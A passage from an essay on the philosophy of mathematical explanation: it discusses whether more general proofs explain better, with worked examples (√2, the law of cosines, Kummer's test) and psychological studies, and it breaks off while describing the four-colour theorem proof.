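Joachim Frans (2021) defends a more modest role for unification. According to the encyclopedia, he treats the understanding that comes from unification as one type of explanatory understanding, and argues that proofs can contribute to it, using examples that include Pythagoras's theorem and the formula for the sum of the first n numbers. The two-row proof of that formula shows how this might work. Writing the sum forwards and backwards also works for 5 + 8 + 11 + 14, where each of the four columns adds up to 19 and the sum is half of 76, or 38. The method works for any sum whose terms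 go up by equal steps, so a reader who has seen the proof once can find all these sums and see that the method depends on the equal steps, whatever the starting number.

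## Can a proof be general and still fail to explain?

The two-row proof and the proof by induction both establish that 1 + 2 + ... + n = n(n + 1)/2 for every n. Since they prove the same statement, if the two-row proof explains more, the reason can't be that its result is more general. The philosopher Mark Steiner used this formula to argue against generality in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978), which D'Alessandro calls the founding document of the recent literature. The formula also has a proof by picture, in which a staircase of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 dots and an upside-down copy of it form a rectangle of 4 × 5 dots, so each staircase has 10. The picture is, if anything, less general than induction, which works for many other theorems, but most people seem to find it more illuminating.

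Steiner began with the old idea that we explain how a thing behaves by deducing it from the thing's essence. The essence of a thing is usually supposed to consist of properties that it has necessarily, but in mathematics all truths are necessary. So he replaced essences with *characterizing properties*, which single out one object or structure within a family of similar ones. For Steiner, a proof explains a theorem if it meets two conditions:

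- The proof uses a characterizing property of something the theorem mentions, and makes it evident that the result depends on this property.
- If we vary the property but keep the idea of the proof, we get proofs of related theorems.

### The square root of 2

One of Steiner's examples is a proof that √2 is *irrational*, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. Squaring a number doubles the exponents of its primes, so every prime in a square has an even exponent. For example, 12 = 2² × 3 and 12² = 2⁴ × 3².

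Suppose that √2 = a/b, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Then a² = 2b². In the prime factorisation of a², the exponent of 2 is even, but in that of 2b² it is odd, because b² has an even exponent of 2 and the extra factor adds one. Equal numbers have the same prime factorisation, so no such fraction exists.

The characterizing property here is the prime factorisation of 2, which no other number shares. We can put other numbers in its place:

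| n | Factorisation | Are all the exponents even? | √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | No | Irrational |
| 4 | 2² | Yes | 2 |
| 12 | 2² × 3 | No | Irrational |
| 36 | 2² × 3² | Yes | 6 |

The argument correctly fails for n = 4. The exponent of 2 is even in both a² and 4b², so there is no contradiction. The same argument works for cube roots, except that the exponents must be multiples of 3 instead of even. This is why √8 is irrational while the cube root of 8 is 2.

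A better-known proof that √2 is irrational is harder to adapt to other square roots. It starts with a fraction a/b in lowest terms and shows that if a² = 2b², then a and b are both even, which is impossible. One step uses the fact that a must be even if a² is. Adapting the proof directly to √12 would require a to be a multiple of 12 whenever a² is, which fails for a = 6 because 36 is a multiple of 12 but 6 is not.

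### Is this still generality?

One theorem covers all these results about square roots: √n is a whole number if every exponent in the prime factorisation of n is even, and irrational otherwise. Specialising this theorem to n = 2 explains, in Dowek's sense, why √2 is irrational. So Steiner's view looks like a version of the generality thesis with a stricter condition on the law.

Lange (2016), in *Explanatory Proofs and Beautiful Proofs*, reads Steiner as requiring that the conclusion change when we vary the property. Gandhi and colleagues' program found the theorem that √p is irrational for every prime p, which doesn't meet this requirement. The theorem leaves open whether it matters that p is prime, and other numbers, such as 12, also have irrational square roots. The theorem about exponents shows exactly when square roots stop being irrational. Aristotle used a similar test, removing features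 of a triangle until it no longer had its angle sum.

Steiner wrote that varying a characterizing property "is what makes a proof explanatory, not simple generality" (quoted in Hafner and Mancosu 2005, *The Varieties of Mathematical Explanation*). A special case that the theorem already contains doesn't count as a variation.

But Steiner's conditions may be too easy to meet. We can prove by long multiplication that 7678 × 3706 = 28454668. The calculation depends on the digits of 3706, which distinguish it from every other number, and if we change the digits and multiply again, we get a different product. Taken literally, his conditions make long multiplication explanatory, even though this product doesn't seem to need explaining. He could reply that these numbers aren't a family in the right sense, but he left "family" undefined. Weber and Verhoeven (2002) also consider his notion of a "proof-idea"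 vague in *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics*.

### Proofs that nobody can vary

Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that some proofs seem explanatory even though they can't be adapted to prove related theorems. One example is the standard proof of the intermediate value theorem. By this theorem, a continuous curve that is negative at one point and positive at another is zero somewhere between them. The proof relies on the real numbers having no gaps. It can't be adapted to fractions, because x² − 2 is negative at 1 and positive at 2 but isn't zero at any fraction. Yet Resnik and Kushner couldn't see how anyone could understand the proof and still ask why the theorem is true.

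Lange gives a similar example from geometry. In a trapezium that is its own mirror image, certain pairs of crossing lines have equal lengths, and the best explanation is the symmetry. If we tilt one side, the trapezium loses its symmetry and the proof no longer works.

Resnik and Kushner concluded that no objective difference separates proofs that explain from proofs that don't. In their view, every proof answers at least one why-question, and a proof is more explanatory if it helps to answer more of them. Lange replies that wanting a particular proof isn't the same as wanting an explanation. Someone might want to see each of the sixteen calculator numbers divided by 37, and afterwards be even more curious about why 37 divides them all.

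Resnik and Kushner base their counterexamples mainly on their own impressions, so Hafner and Mancosu are not convinced. They look instead for a proof that a mathematician published to explain something other mathematicians had found puzzling.

### A test that works for any sequence

Their example concerns infinite sums of positive terms. Some of these *converge*, meaning they approach a finite total, as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... approaches 1. Others, such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., *diverge*, meaning they grow without bound. A common way to show that a sum converges is to compare it with one we know converges.

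In 1835 Ernst Kummer published a test that seems to do without this comparison. To test the sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ..., choose any positive numbers B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, and calculate

Bₙ × aₙ/aₙ₊₁ − Bₙ₊₁.

If this expression approaches a limit above zero as n grows, the sum converges. For example, in the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., aₙ = 1/n². If we choose Bₙ = n, the expression equals (n + 1)/n, which approaches 1, so the sum converges. If we choose Bₙ = 1, the expression approaches 0 and the test is inconclusive.

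It is strange that we can choose any positive numbers for the Bₙ. Otto Stolz found a very short proof in the 1880s. If the limit is above zero, then from some point on, Bₙ₊₁aₙ₊₁ is smaller than Bₙaₙ by at least a fixed positive multiple of aₙ₊₁. The products never fall below zero, so these drops have a finite total, and therefore so do the terms of the sum.

Alfred Pringsheim thought this only confirmed the test. In 1916 he published another proof, which he said gave "the true reason why" the numbers can be arbitrary. In this proof, if 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + ... converges, Kummer's test is an ordinary comparison with that sum. If it diverges, some algebra turns the test into a comparison with a different, convergent sum. In the example with Bₙ = n, the other sum is 1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + 1/(3 × 4) + ..., which totals 1. So whatever numbers we choose, the test amounts to a comparison with a convergent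 sum.

Hafner and Mancosu argue that Steiner can't account for this explanation. A characterizing property has to single something out, but the numbers Bₙ are arbitrary. Pringsheim's proof uses the property that 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + ... either converges or diverges, which is true of every positive sequence, just as every whole number is even or odd. Steiner might say that the proof characterizes the set of all positive sequences. But he had rejected the same move for proofs by induction, because the set of whole numbers doesn't appear in the formula for 1 + 2 + ... + n. If he allowed it, induction would count as explanatory, because it can be varied too. For example, induction in steps of 2 proves that 2 + 4 + ... + e = e(e + 2)/4, and in steps of 3 that 3 + 6 + ... + t = t(t + 3)/6.

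The example is also awkward for the generality thesis. Kummer's test puzzled mathematicians because it was so general. Stolz's proof covers every sequence with a single argument, while Pringsheim's needs two cases, so if we count cases as Dowek does, Stolz's proof should explain more.

But mathematicians didn't agree about which proof was better. Hafner and Mancosu themselves quote Konrad Knopp's remark that Stolz's proof was the first to make the test fully intelligible, which weakens the counterexample. Molinini (2012) offers another counterexample, a proof from Leonhard Euler's 1750 work on mechanics. Euler considered the proof explanatory, and according to Molinini, Steiner's model can't account for this.

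### Pythagoras's theorem as a special case

If a triangle has a right angle between sides a and b, and the third side is c, then a² + b² = c². The law of cosines extends this to any angle C between a and b:

c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C

Pythagoras's theorem follows immediately from the law of cosines, because the cosine of a right angle is 0. This proof derives the theorem from a more general law, but Wilhelm thinks it explains less than Euclid's proof.

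Textbooks usually prove the law of cosines by drawing a perpendicular to get right-angled triangles and applying Pythagoras's theorem to them. If we then derive Pythagoras's theorem from the law, we only get back what we put in. This may be one reason the derivation doesn't seem to explain the theorem. The proof of the law is about an arbitrary triangle and the last step specialises it, so Dowek's definition still counts the derivation as an explanation, which seems wrong.

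A different proof of Pythagoras's theorem uses similar figures. A perpendicular from the right angle to the hypotenuse c divides the triangle into two smaller ones with the same angles as the whole, whose longest sides are a and b. For triangles of the same shape, the area is proportional to the square of the longest side, so the three areas are ka², kb² and kc² for some number k. The two small triangles make up the large one, so ka² + kb² = kc², and dividing by k gives a² + b² = c². If the sides are 3, 4 and 5, the areas are 2.16, 3.84 and 6.

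This proof shows that the squares come from areas, and why the angle has to be a right angle. In a triangle with angles A, B and C, where C is the largest, c is the longest side. We can draw smaller triangles of the same shape inward from sides a and b, with a and b as their longest sides. At the corner between a and b, these triangles take up angles equal to A and B. If C is a right angle, A and B add up to C and the small triangles fit exactly. If C is larger, they leave a gap, so a² + b² is less than c².

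Weber and Verhoeven point out that both proofs meet Steiner's conditions, since we can also vary the angle in the law of cosines. They conclude that it takes a pair of matching proofs, rather than a single proof, to explain anything, and that the pair explains a contrast, such as why a² + b² equals c² in right-angled triangles but is less than c² when the angle is obtuse. The law of cosines explains this contrast well, because the cosine is 0 at 90 degrees and negative beyond it. But if we have used Pythagoras's theorem to prove the law, it doesn't explain why squares are involved.

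But we can also prove the law without Pythagoras's theorem. The perpendicular from a corner divides the opposite side into two parts, which gives one equation for each side:

a = b cos C + c cos B

b = a cos C + c cos A

c = a cos B + b cos A

If the perpendicular falls outside the triangle, one of the parts is negative. Multiplying the equations by a, b and c respectively, then adding the first two and subtracting the third, gives the law of cosines, a² + b² − c² = 2ab cos C. If we set C to 90 degrees from the start, the equations describe the same two small triangles as the proof by similar figures. Specialising this version of the law is no longer circular, and it explains about as much as that proof does. So whether the law explains the theorem depends on how we prove the law.

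### Symmetry for symmetry

In Lange's own 2014 account, a proof explains a theorem if it derives whatever is striking about the theorem from a similar feature of the setting. For example, it might derive a symmetry in the result from a symmetry in the problem.

One example concerns complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers and i² = −1. The *conjugate* of a + bi is a − bi. The equation z² − 2z + 2 = 0 has the solutions 1 + i and 1 − i, and z³ + 6z − 20 = 0 has the solutions 2, −1 + 3i and −1 − 3i. In both cases, the conjugate of each solution is also a solution. In 1746 Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that this is true of every polynomial equation with real coefficients.

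We can prove this by calculation. Multiplying out shows that the conjugate of a product is the product of the conjugates, and the same holds for sums. So replacing z with its conjugate changes the polynomial's value to its conjugate. If the value was 0, it stays 0. Lange calls this a brute-force proof because it just puts everything into the equation and calculates, so the symmetry between the solutions looks like a coincidence of the algebra.

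His explanation is that i and −i play exactly the same role. Both square to −1, and nothing in the axioms distinguishes them. If we swap them everywhere, every truth about complex numbers remains true. The swap doesn't change an equation with real coefficients, so it can't change the equation's set of solutions either. It does change the equation z − i = 0, whose only solution is i.

Both proofs cover every polynomial with real coefficients, so if one explains more, it isn't because it is more general. But the proofs are more alike than Lange suggests, since checking that the swap is harmless takes the same calculations about sums and products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another doubt, from Otávio Bueno and a co-author, about whether the feature Lange picks out is a symmetry.

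A clearer case comes from the mathematician Paul Zeitz. A computer picks a random number p between 0 and 1. Someone then makes a coin that lands heads with probability p and tosses it 2,000 times. The chance of exactly 1,000 heads is 1/2,001, and so is the chance of any other number of heads from 0 to 2,000. You can prove this with calculus, through a page of algebra in which nearly everything cancels. Zeitz preferred a proof in which the computer also picks a random number between 0 and 1 for each toss, and the toss counts as heads if this number is below p. The number of heads then depends only on where p ranks among the 2,001 random numbers, and every rank is equally likely. Both proofs work for any number of tosses, but only the second shows why every number of heads has the same chance.

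Lange thinks it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof if nothing about the result is striking. One unremarkable result is that the integral of x³ − 5x + 2 from 1 to 3 is 4. The same would apply to the product 7678 × 3706, so this condition would exclude the empty generalisations that Dowek's definition allows.

A drawback of Lange's account is that explanation depends on what people notice. Lange accepts that extraterrestrials who found other features striking should regard other proofs as explanatory. But a proof must do more than impress its audience to count as explanatory, because once we have settled on a feature, the proof must still derive it from a similar one.

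### Coincidences

Someone who has seen only the two equations above might ask why the complex solutions of both come in conjugate pairs. D'Alembert's theorem answers this. But consider another theorem that covers both equations:

If something is an equilateral triangle or one of these two equations, then it is either a triangle with equal angles or an equation whose complex solutions come in conjugate pairs.

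This statement is true and implies both cases, but Lange says it doesn't explain them. That fits his requirement of a common proof. Dowek can agree about this example, since the obvious proof would treat the triangles and the two equations separately and so wouldn't be generic.

On Lange's account, if a result is striking because it holds in every case, an explanation has to derive it from something the cases have in common. If it can't be derived that way, the result may be a *mathematical coincidence*. For example, the digits of e = 2.718281828... repeat 1828 straight away, and Lange, following Timothy Gowers, thinks there is no reason why.

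A proof can also make a result look like a coincidence when it isn't. To add up the numbers from 1 to n, we can pair the first with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. For n = 6, this gives three pairs that each add up to 7, or 21 in total. For n = 7, it gives three pairs that each add up to 8, with 4 left over, or 28 in total. If we work out the formulas for even and odd n separately, both turn out to be n(n + 1)/2, which looks like a coincidence. The two-row proof shows that it isn't one, because the numbers are balanced around their midpoint, (n + 1)/2, whether n is even or odd, so their sum is always n times the midpoint.

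Induction falls between proofs that explain and proofs that don't. To prove by induction that the product of three consecutive numbers is always a multiple of 6, we check 1 × 2 × 3 and then derive each later case from the one before. This gives the first case special treatment. We can instead treat every case alike by noting that of any three consecutive numbers, at least one is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3. Lange thinks the inductive proof still has some explanatory value because it nearly treats the cases alike.

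### Other objects and other circumstances

Only some ways of making a law more general seem to help. In 2003 the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward drew a distinction for science that fits many of these examples. A law can be general because it covers many kinds of object, or because it would still hold if the object we are asking about were different. They count only the second kind of generality as *explanatory depth*.

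For example, a stone dropped from a tower falls 4.9 metres in the first second. Galileo's law of falling bodies also covers apples and cannonballs, but we learn nothing more about the stone from that. With Newton's laws we can work out that the stone would fall 9.8 metres if the Earth had twice its mass and the same size. We can also work out how it would fall from a height of thousands of kilometres, where Galileo's law is no longer accurate. For Hitchcock and Woodward, explaining how something behaves means showing what its behaviour depends on. We learn this by considering changes to the thing itself, and extending the law to cover other things doesn't help.

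This explains well what is wrong with the law that combines Kepler's laws with Boyle's. That law covers gases as well as planets, but it doesn't cover any change to a planet that Kepler's laws don't already cover. The theorem about triangles and two equations has the same fault.

It is less clear how the distinction applies to pure mathematics. We can imagine a heavier Earth, but not a number 2 with a different factorisation. At best we can replace 2 with another number, as Steiner does, but then we are again considering other objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions whether we can meaningfully vary mathematical facts. She and Lange both argue that being able to say what would happen if things were different does not correspond to explanatory power in mathematics.

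The law of cosines supports the view that a proof can be general and still fail to explain. If two sides of a triangle are 3 and 4 and the angle between them is C, the third side c is given by c² = 25 − 24 cos C. So c² is 13 at 60 degrees, 25 at 90 degrees and 37 at 120 degrees. The law covers every change in the angle, so it should be deep. But if we used Pythagoras's theorem to prove the law, it doesn't explain why c² is 25 at 90 degrees, because the proof already assumes the theorem that gives that result.

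### Simplicity and structure

Wilhelm uses "depth" differently, and holds that the more explanatory of two proofs is the one that better balances *simplicity* and *structural depth*. A proof is simpler if, written out in formal logic, it has fewer and shorter lines and fewer non-logical symbols. It is structurally deeper if the facts it uses reveal more about the mathematical structures in question. A fact about how the primes are distributed, for example, is deeper than a fact about one particular prime. General facts will often be deeper in this sense, but Wilhelm judges depth by how much structure a fact reveals, not by how much it summarises.

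The account also covers proofs by contradiction, which many people find less explanatory than direct proofs. The proof about √2 doesn't need a contradiction. For any positive whole numbers p and q, the exponent of 2 is even in p² and odd in 2q², so p² and 2q² differ and p/q isn't √2. Wilhelm writes this out in seven lines, and the version with a contradiction in eight. The direct proof also establishes a series of facts about the numbers, whereas many lines in a proof by contradiction follow only from a false assumption.

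Wilhelm compares only proofs of the same theorem from the same premises, and accepts that the ranking can change with the premises. If the premises for Pythagoras's theorem include the law of cosines, the proof that substitutes 90 degrees into that law takes a few lines and uses a deep fact, so it should rank high. The preference for Euclid's proof makes more sense if we have to prove the law first.

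Philosophers also disagree about whether nearly all proofs explain or only a few do. Wilhelm suggests that a proof counts as an explanation if it is explanatory enough for the context, so both sides could be right in different contexts.

Wilhelm's account is weakest in how it balances depth against simplicity, because Wilhelm clarifies depth only by examples and doesn't say how much weight each should get. This makes no difference for the calculator numbers, where the algebra is both simpler and deeper than the sixteen divisions. But it matters for Kummer's test, because Stolz's proof is simpler, while Pringsheim's reveals more about how the test is related to ordinary comparisons. Depending on the weights, the account could support Pringsheim's view or Knopp's.

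## Do people find general explanations more explanatory?

Pringsheim and Knopp disagreed about which proof of Kummer's test was illuminating. Philosophers often argue from individual judgements like theirs, or from their own impressions. One person's opinion is weak evidence, so a few researchers have asked larger groups.

### Nine arguments about one equation

In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (2021), Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues gave 38 research mathematicians nine arguments for the same statement: if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x is 1 or 4. Each mathematician saw twenty pairs of arguments and chose the one in each that better explained why the statement holds. The researchers told them not to consider how a particular audience might receive the arguments.

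The researchers used the 760 choices to score each argument. In their model, if one argument scores d points higher than another, the chance that a mathematician prefers it is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of three points means 95%.

| Argument | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Moves everything to one side and factorises, in ordinary prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | Just states the factorised equation | 1.23 |
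| Substitution | Puts x = y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Shows that a third solution would make 1 equal to 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
| Two-column | Same reasoning as the elementary argument, in more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Expands the polynomial as a Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube with side x into a block | −1.97 |
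| Experimental | Finds solutions very close to 1 and 4 by computer | −2.70 |

The mathematicians agreed closely. When the researchers split them randomly into two halves and scored the arguments separately for each half, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The proof by contradiction scored far higher than the picture, though many philosophers would have expected the opposite. Since there was only one example of each kind, this difference may be specific to these two arguments and not hold for pictures and proofs by contradiction in general.

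The elementary and two-column arguments use the same reasoning, so neither is more general. The model's formula still implies that a mathematician would prefer the elementary version, which is in prose, about 85% of the time. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail in the two-column version hinders expert readers. If so, the mathematicians were partly judging how easy the argument was to follow, despite the instructions.

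The study provides little evidence about generality, since all nine arguments concern the same equation. The experimental argument came last. It uses Newton's method, which works for a huge range of equations, so this result fits the earlier finding that very general methods can explain very little. But the argument only locates solutions near 1 and 4, so the mathematicians may have rejected it because it hardly counts as a proof.

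It is also unclear how much there was to explain. Lange might say that such an unremarkable result needs only a proof. The mathematicians agreed closely, which suggests that they made sense of the question. But they had to pick one argument from each pair, so someone who thought that neither explained anything might have picked the clearer one.

### Nine divided by three

People also prefer some explanations to others when none of them involves a general statement. In *Principles Used to Evaluate Mathematical Explanations*, Johnson, Johnston and colleagues (2017) asked 97 online participants to rate thirty explanations such as "9 ÷ 3 = 3 because 3 × 3 = 9". On average, participants rated this kind of explanation higher than the reverse, "3 × 3 = 9 because 9 ÷ 3 = 3". They also preferred it to "9 ÷ 3 = 3 because 3 + 3 + 3 = 9", which takes two steps, from addition to multiplication and then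 to division.

Johnson and colleagues predicted the average ratings well by counting the steps and adding an 18% penalty for each step in the wrong direction, such as from division to multiplication. So lay people seem to feel that explanation in arithmetic has a direction, as it does for the flagpole and its shadow, even when neither fact is more general than the other.

Schooling might account for some of this. Johnson and colleagues reply that children learn subtraction before multiplication, yet people thought multiplication explained more. People therefore weren't just favouring the operations they learned first. They may still have preferred what was familiar, because many of them learned to check a division by multiplying.

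### What mathematicians write

One can also look at mathematicians' papers rather than ask them directly. Mejía Ramos and colleagues describe an earlier count that found explanatory language about half as often in mathematics papers as in physics papers. But counting words is a crude method, because an author may use "explain" when describing notation, or give the reason for a theorem without using the word.

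D'Alessandro (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Study Mathematical Practice*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read 5,000 randomly chosen mathematics papers, 25 at a time, and report passages about why a result is true. The model could have invented quotations, so D'Alessandro looked up many of its references and found them accurate. The bigger problem was that it reported too much, including passages that merely called something "nice" or mentioned a generalisation. D'Alessandro therefore had it recheck its reports and drop every example with another plausible reading.

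This left about 1,250 examples from 735 papers. After looking through them, D'Alessandro estimated that 20% clearly concern explanation, 20% show little sign of it, and 60% are borderline. On these figures, about 3% of the 5,000 papers contain a clear case and about 12% contain at least a borderline one. The percentages depend on one person's estimate, and running the filter again didn't remove the remaining weak examples. D'Alessandro expects the model missed few good examples but gives no count.

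Some of the passages do connect explanation with generality. The mathematician Terry Gannon, for instance, writes that mathematicians usually explain the A-D-E pattern, which appears in several parts of mathematics, by finding one combinatorial fact behind all its forms. When D'Alessandro asked Gemini which theory best fitted the collection, it named Kitcher's theory of unification, along with theories that appeal to the properties of the objects themselves. But the original search instructions listed "proofs that unify different cases" among the things to look for, so the collection may contain more of these than a neutral search would have found.

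Gemini also picked out examples that fit unification badly. In one, an author explains why a single step of an algorithm works. In another, the author explains that a certain feature makes a conjecture fail for one arrangement. This second author was explaining an exception to a pattern, though a defender of generality could say that the same feature would cause the same trouble elsewhere.

### Robots with pointy feet

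Psychologists have mostly studied what happens when people try to explain things themselves. In the first experiment in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2010), 150 people studied pictures of eight robots, four "glorps" and four "drents". Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so body shape gave an obvious rule that worked for six of the eight. The feet gave a subtler rule that worked for all eight. No two robots had the same shape of feet, but all the glorps' feet were pointy and all the drents' feet were flat.

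Half the participants had to explain why each robot might belong to its type, and the other half had to describe it. Afterwards the researchers asked them all how glorps and drents differed:

| Task | Gave the rule about feet | Gave the rule about bodies | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | 26 | 14 | 35 |
| Describe | 6 | 40 | 29 |

The describers mentioned feet more often than the explainers did, so the explainers didn't succeed just by paying more attention to feet. The describers were also better at recognising most of the original robots later. In a second experiment, with 240 people, the comparison group thought aloud, and everyone knew they would have to classify robots afterwards. Forty-eight of the 120 explainers gave the rule about feet as their answer, compared with 16 of the 120 others.

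Williams and Lombrozo had predicted this from theories like Kitcher's. If explaining something means fitting it into a wider pattern, people who are trying to explain should look for wider patterns. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* measured separately how people come up with hypotheses and how they evaluate them, and found that explaining helps people come up with the right one.

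This is probably the best evidence that people connect explanation with generality. But one rule in the experiment was more general than the other only in that it covered eight robots instead of six. Participants had no reason to think that pointy feet make a robot a glorp. For all they knew, the rule just happened to hold, as it might happen that every apple in a certain basket is red. So the experiment doesn't show whether people who explain want laws or whether any pattern without exceptions would satisfy them.

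### When the pattern has exceptions

The same habit can mislead people. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), had 240 people sort ten vehicles into two types, "Dax" and "Kez". Each vehicle had its own colour, so people could sort them all correctly by memorising the colours. They could also use a pattern, because one type suited cold climates and the other hot ones. This pattern was reliable for half the participants. For the rest, the researchers swapped two of the climate features in each round, so the pattern was wrong for two of the ten vehicles.

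When the pattern was reliable, the people who explained learned slightly faster than those who thought aloud, though the difference could have been due to chance. When the pattern had exceptions, the explainers learned more slowly, and 52% of them never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within the fifteen rounds allowed, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. The explainers had learned more about the climate features and less about the colours.

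In a second experiment, 164 people had to learn who gives to charity. They could memorise each individual's name and face or rely on patterns in age and personality. When the patterns had exceptions, people who explained as they went along made more mistakes than people who only expected to explain later. They did especially badly on the exceptions, even in the fifth and last round, after the researchers had corrected them several times.

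In mathematics, a proof protects us from this mistake. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, and someone looking for a pattern might conclude that it always does. But for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41². Nobody can prove a universal statement that has an exception. So a preference for broad patterns does less harm to someone who goes on to look for a proof than to someone guessing how generous strangers are.

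### Effects that nobody has checked

Other research seems to point the opposite way. Suppose a patient has a rash. One disease causes only a rash, and another causes a rash and a change in the blood. Both are equally common and always produce their effects, and nobody has tested the patient's blood, so the evidence favours neither disease. But the psychologists Sangeet Khemlani, Abigail Sussman and Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2011 that people facing such choices tend to prefer the explanation that predicts less. That explanation has a narrower *latent scope*, which means it predicts fewer effects that nobody has observed.

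General laws have a very wide latent scope. Someone who has seen only the row of 4s and then hears that the same thing happens with every digit from 1 to 9 has eight new predictions to check. If people dislike unchecked predictions, they should be suspicious of the law.

In some of these experiments, people judged which explanation was more satisfying, so the result bears on what they find explanatory. But it need not conflict with a preference for general explanations. The participants could not settle the unchecked prediction, whereas the proof of the law about digits settles all nine cases at once. And the robots that made people favour the wider rule were all visible. People may well like patterns that cover more of what they have seen and still distrust claims about what they haven't. These two preferences would conflict for a general conjecture that nobody has proved, such as Hadwiger's.

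### Generality as an aid to memory

Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos, who worked on the study of the nine arguments, have a theory that could account for much of this. They hold that an explanation is whatever produces understanding in the right sort of way. To understand something, on their view, is to have a well-organised *schema* of it, a structure in long-term memory that links pieces of knowledge. A strong chess player, for example, has a schema for a common opening and so doesn't need to work out each position piece by piece.

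New schemas have to pass through *working memory*, which contains what we are thinking about. It holds only a few items and loses them within about half a minute unless we keep repeating them. We therefore understand more from a proof if it directs our attention to what matters and doesn't give us too much to keep in mind at once.

This suggests why general proofs so often seem to explain more. By the time readers reach the last of the sixteen divisions, they have forgotten the first, and they have only a list to remember. The formula 1,221(91a + 10d) replaces the list with a single item. The features that Steiner and Lange consider essential could help similarly, by showing readers what to notice and what to connect it with.

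But on this theory generality is only a means, and it can fail. The law for all bases is more general than the long division in base ten, but someone who has never worked in another base may be unable to follow the notation and learn nothing from it. For that reader, the narrower proof explains more. Dowek's requirement that an explanation be short and quick to run also looks less arbitrary if its purpose is to keep the explanation within the limits of human memory.

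The theory predicts that people will agree about how explanatory simple proofs are, because their memories work in much the same way, and disagree more about specialised proofs, because they know different things. So it doesn't make explanation a matter of taste. Inglis and Mejía Ramos suggest testing the theory directly by having mathematicians produce random numbers while they read a proof. This would use up working memory, so if the theory is right, they should find the proof less explanatory.

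### Rich knowledge without a reason

D'Alessandro and Lehet, in *A Noetic Account of Explanation in Mathematics*, agree that explanations are what produce the right kind of understanding, a view they call *noeticism*. They deny that this understanding consists in having good schemas. Someone who follows Nummela's proof learns hardly anything new about arithmetic and may know nothing else about calculator numbers, but does know why 37 divides them. Specialists in graph colouring, by contrast, have a vast and well-organised body of knowledge, which the computer proof of the four-colour theorem draws on, yet they still want to know why four colours are enough.

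Inglis and Mejía Ramos could reply that explanation comes in degrees, and that Nummela's proof improves our schemas a little more than the sixteen divisions do. D'Alessandro and Lehet grant this, but think the proof is a complete success, not just better than a very poor rival. That seems right, since the fact is trivial, not the explanation. The objection doesn't undermine the point about memory, though, because working memory can limit which proofs we can use even if understanding why something is true differs from knowing a lot about it.

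In their own account, a piece of mathematics explains if it meets an *explanatory objective*, a demand for a particular sort of insight. They sort these objectives into four overlapping families. We may want to see how a result fits into a larger picture, to grasp it intuitively, to learn what it depends on, or to see why something surprising was to be expected. A more general law mainly serves the first aim. The law for all bases gives a wider view, but the long division in base ten may be easier to grasp, and neither is the better explanation for every purpose. Whether a proof meets a given objective is still a matter of fact, and a reader can be wrong about it.

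D'Alessandro and Lehet suggest that mathematicians with no special aim in mind look for clarity. That would explain both the agreement about the nine arguments and the low score of the two-column version. But their account takes for granted much of what we wanted to know. They say that a proof meets the objective in the calculator case if it intelligibly presents a reason that accounts for the divisibility. The generality thesis is meant to explain what makes something a reason that accounts for a fact, and not just a set of premises that entail it.

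### How much a judgement proves

If mathematicians agreed about every pair of proofs, a theory of what they count as explanatory would have to fit their judgements. The two-column argument would already be a problem for such a theory if it considered only the mathematical content. A theory of what mathematicians *ought* to count as explanatory would be easier to defend. Wilhelm, who holds that explanatoriness is objective, could say that the layout distracted them.

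Even if mathematicians agreed about which arguments feel satisfying, that would not show they were right, since their similar training or similar memories could produce the agreement. The feeling can also mislead, since the people who explained the vehicles were more likely than the others to report the climate pattern even when it repeatedly failed.

None of these studies varies the generality of a proof while keeping everything else the same, though this wouldn't be hard to do. One group could read that 12345679 × 9 = 111111111 and that multiplying both sides by 4 gives 444444444. Another could read the same lines with n in place of 4, followed by a line that sets n to 4. If the second group found the result no better explained than the first group did, that would suggest the first group had already seen that the digit didn't matter.

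## Do proofs found by computers explain their theorems?

The best-known proof that seems not to explain its theorem is the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. (Countries that touch only at a point don't count as neighbours.) Kenneth Appel, Wolfgang Haken and John Koch proved it in 1976, using a computer for much of the work.

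The computer proof of the four-colour theorem uses a strategy from the nineteenth century. Suppose that some maps need a fifth colour, and consider one with the fewest countries. Like every map, it has a country with five neighbours or fewer. If this country has only three neighbours, we can give its land to one of them. The new map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. When we restore the country, its neighbours use at most three colours, so it can have the fourth. The original map therefore didn't need a fifth colour, which contradicts our assumption.

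When a country's four neighbours are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around it, we have to free one of those colours. If no chain of red and green countries links the red neighbour to the green one, we can swap red and green in every country that such chains connect to the red neighbour. That neighbour turns green, which frees red. If there is a linking chain, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so we can swap blue and yellow on one side of it instead.

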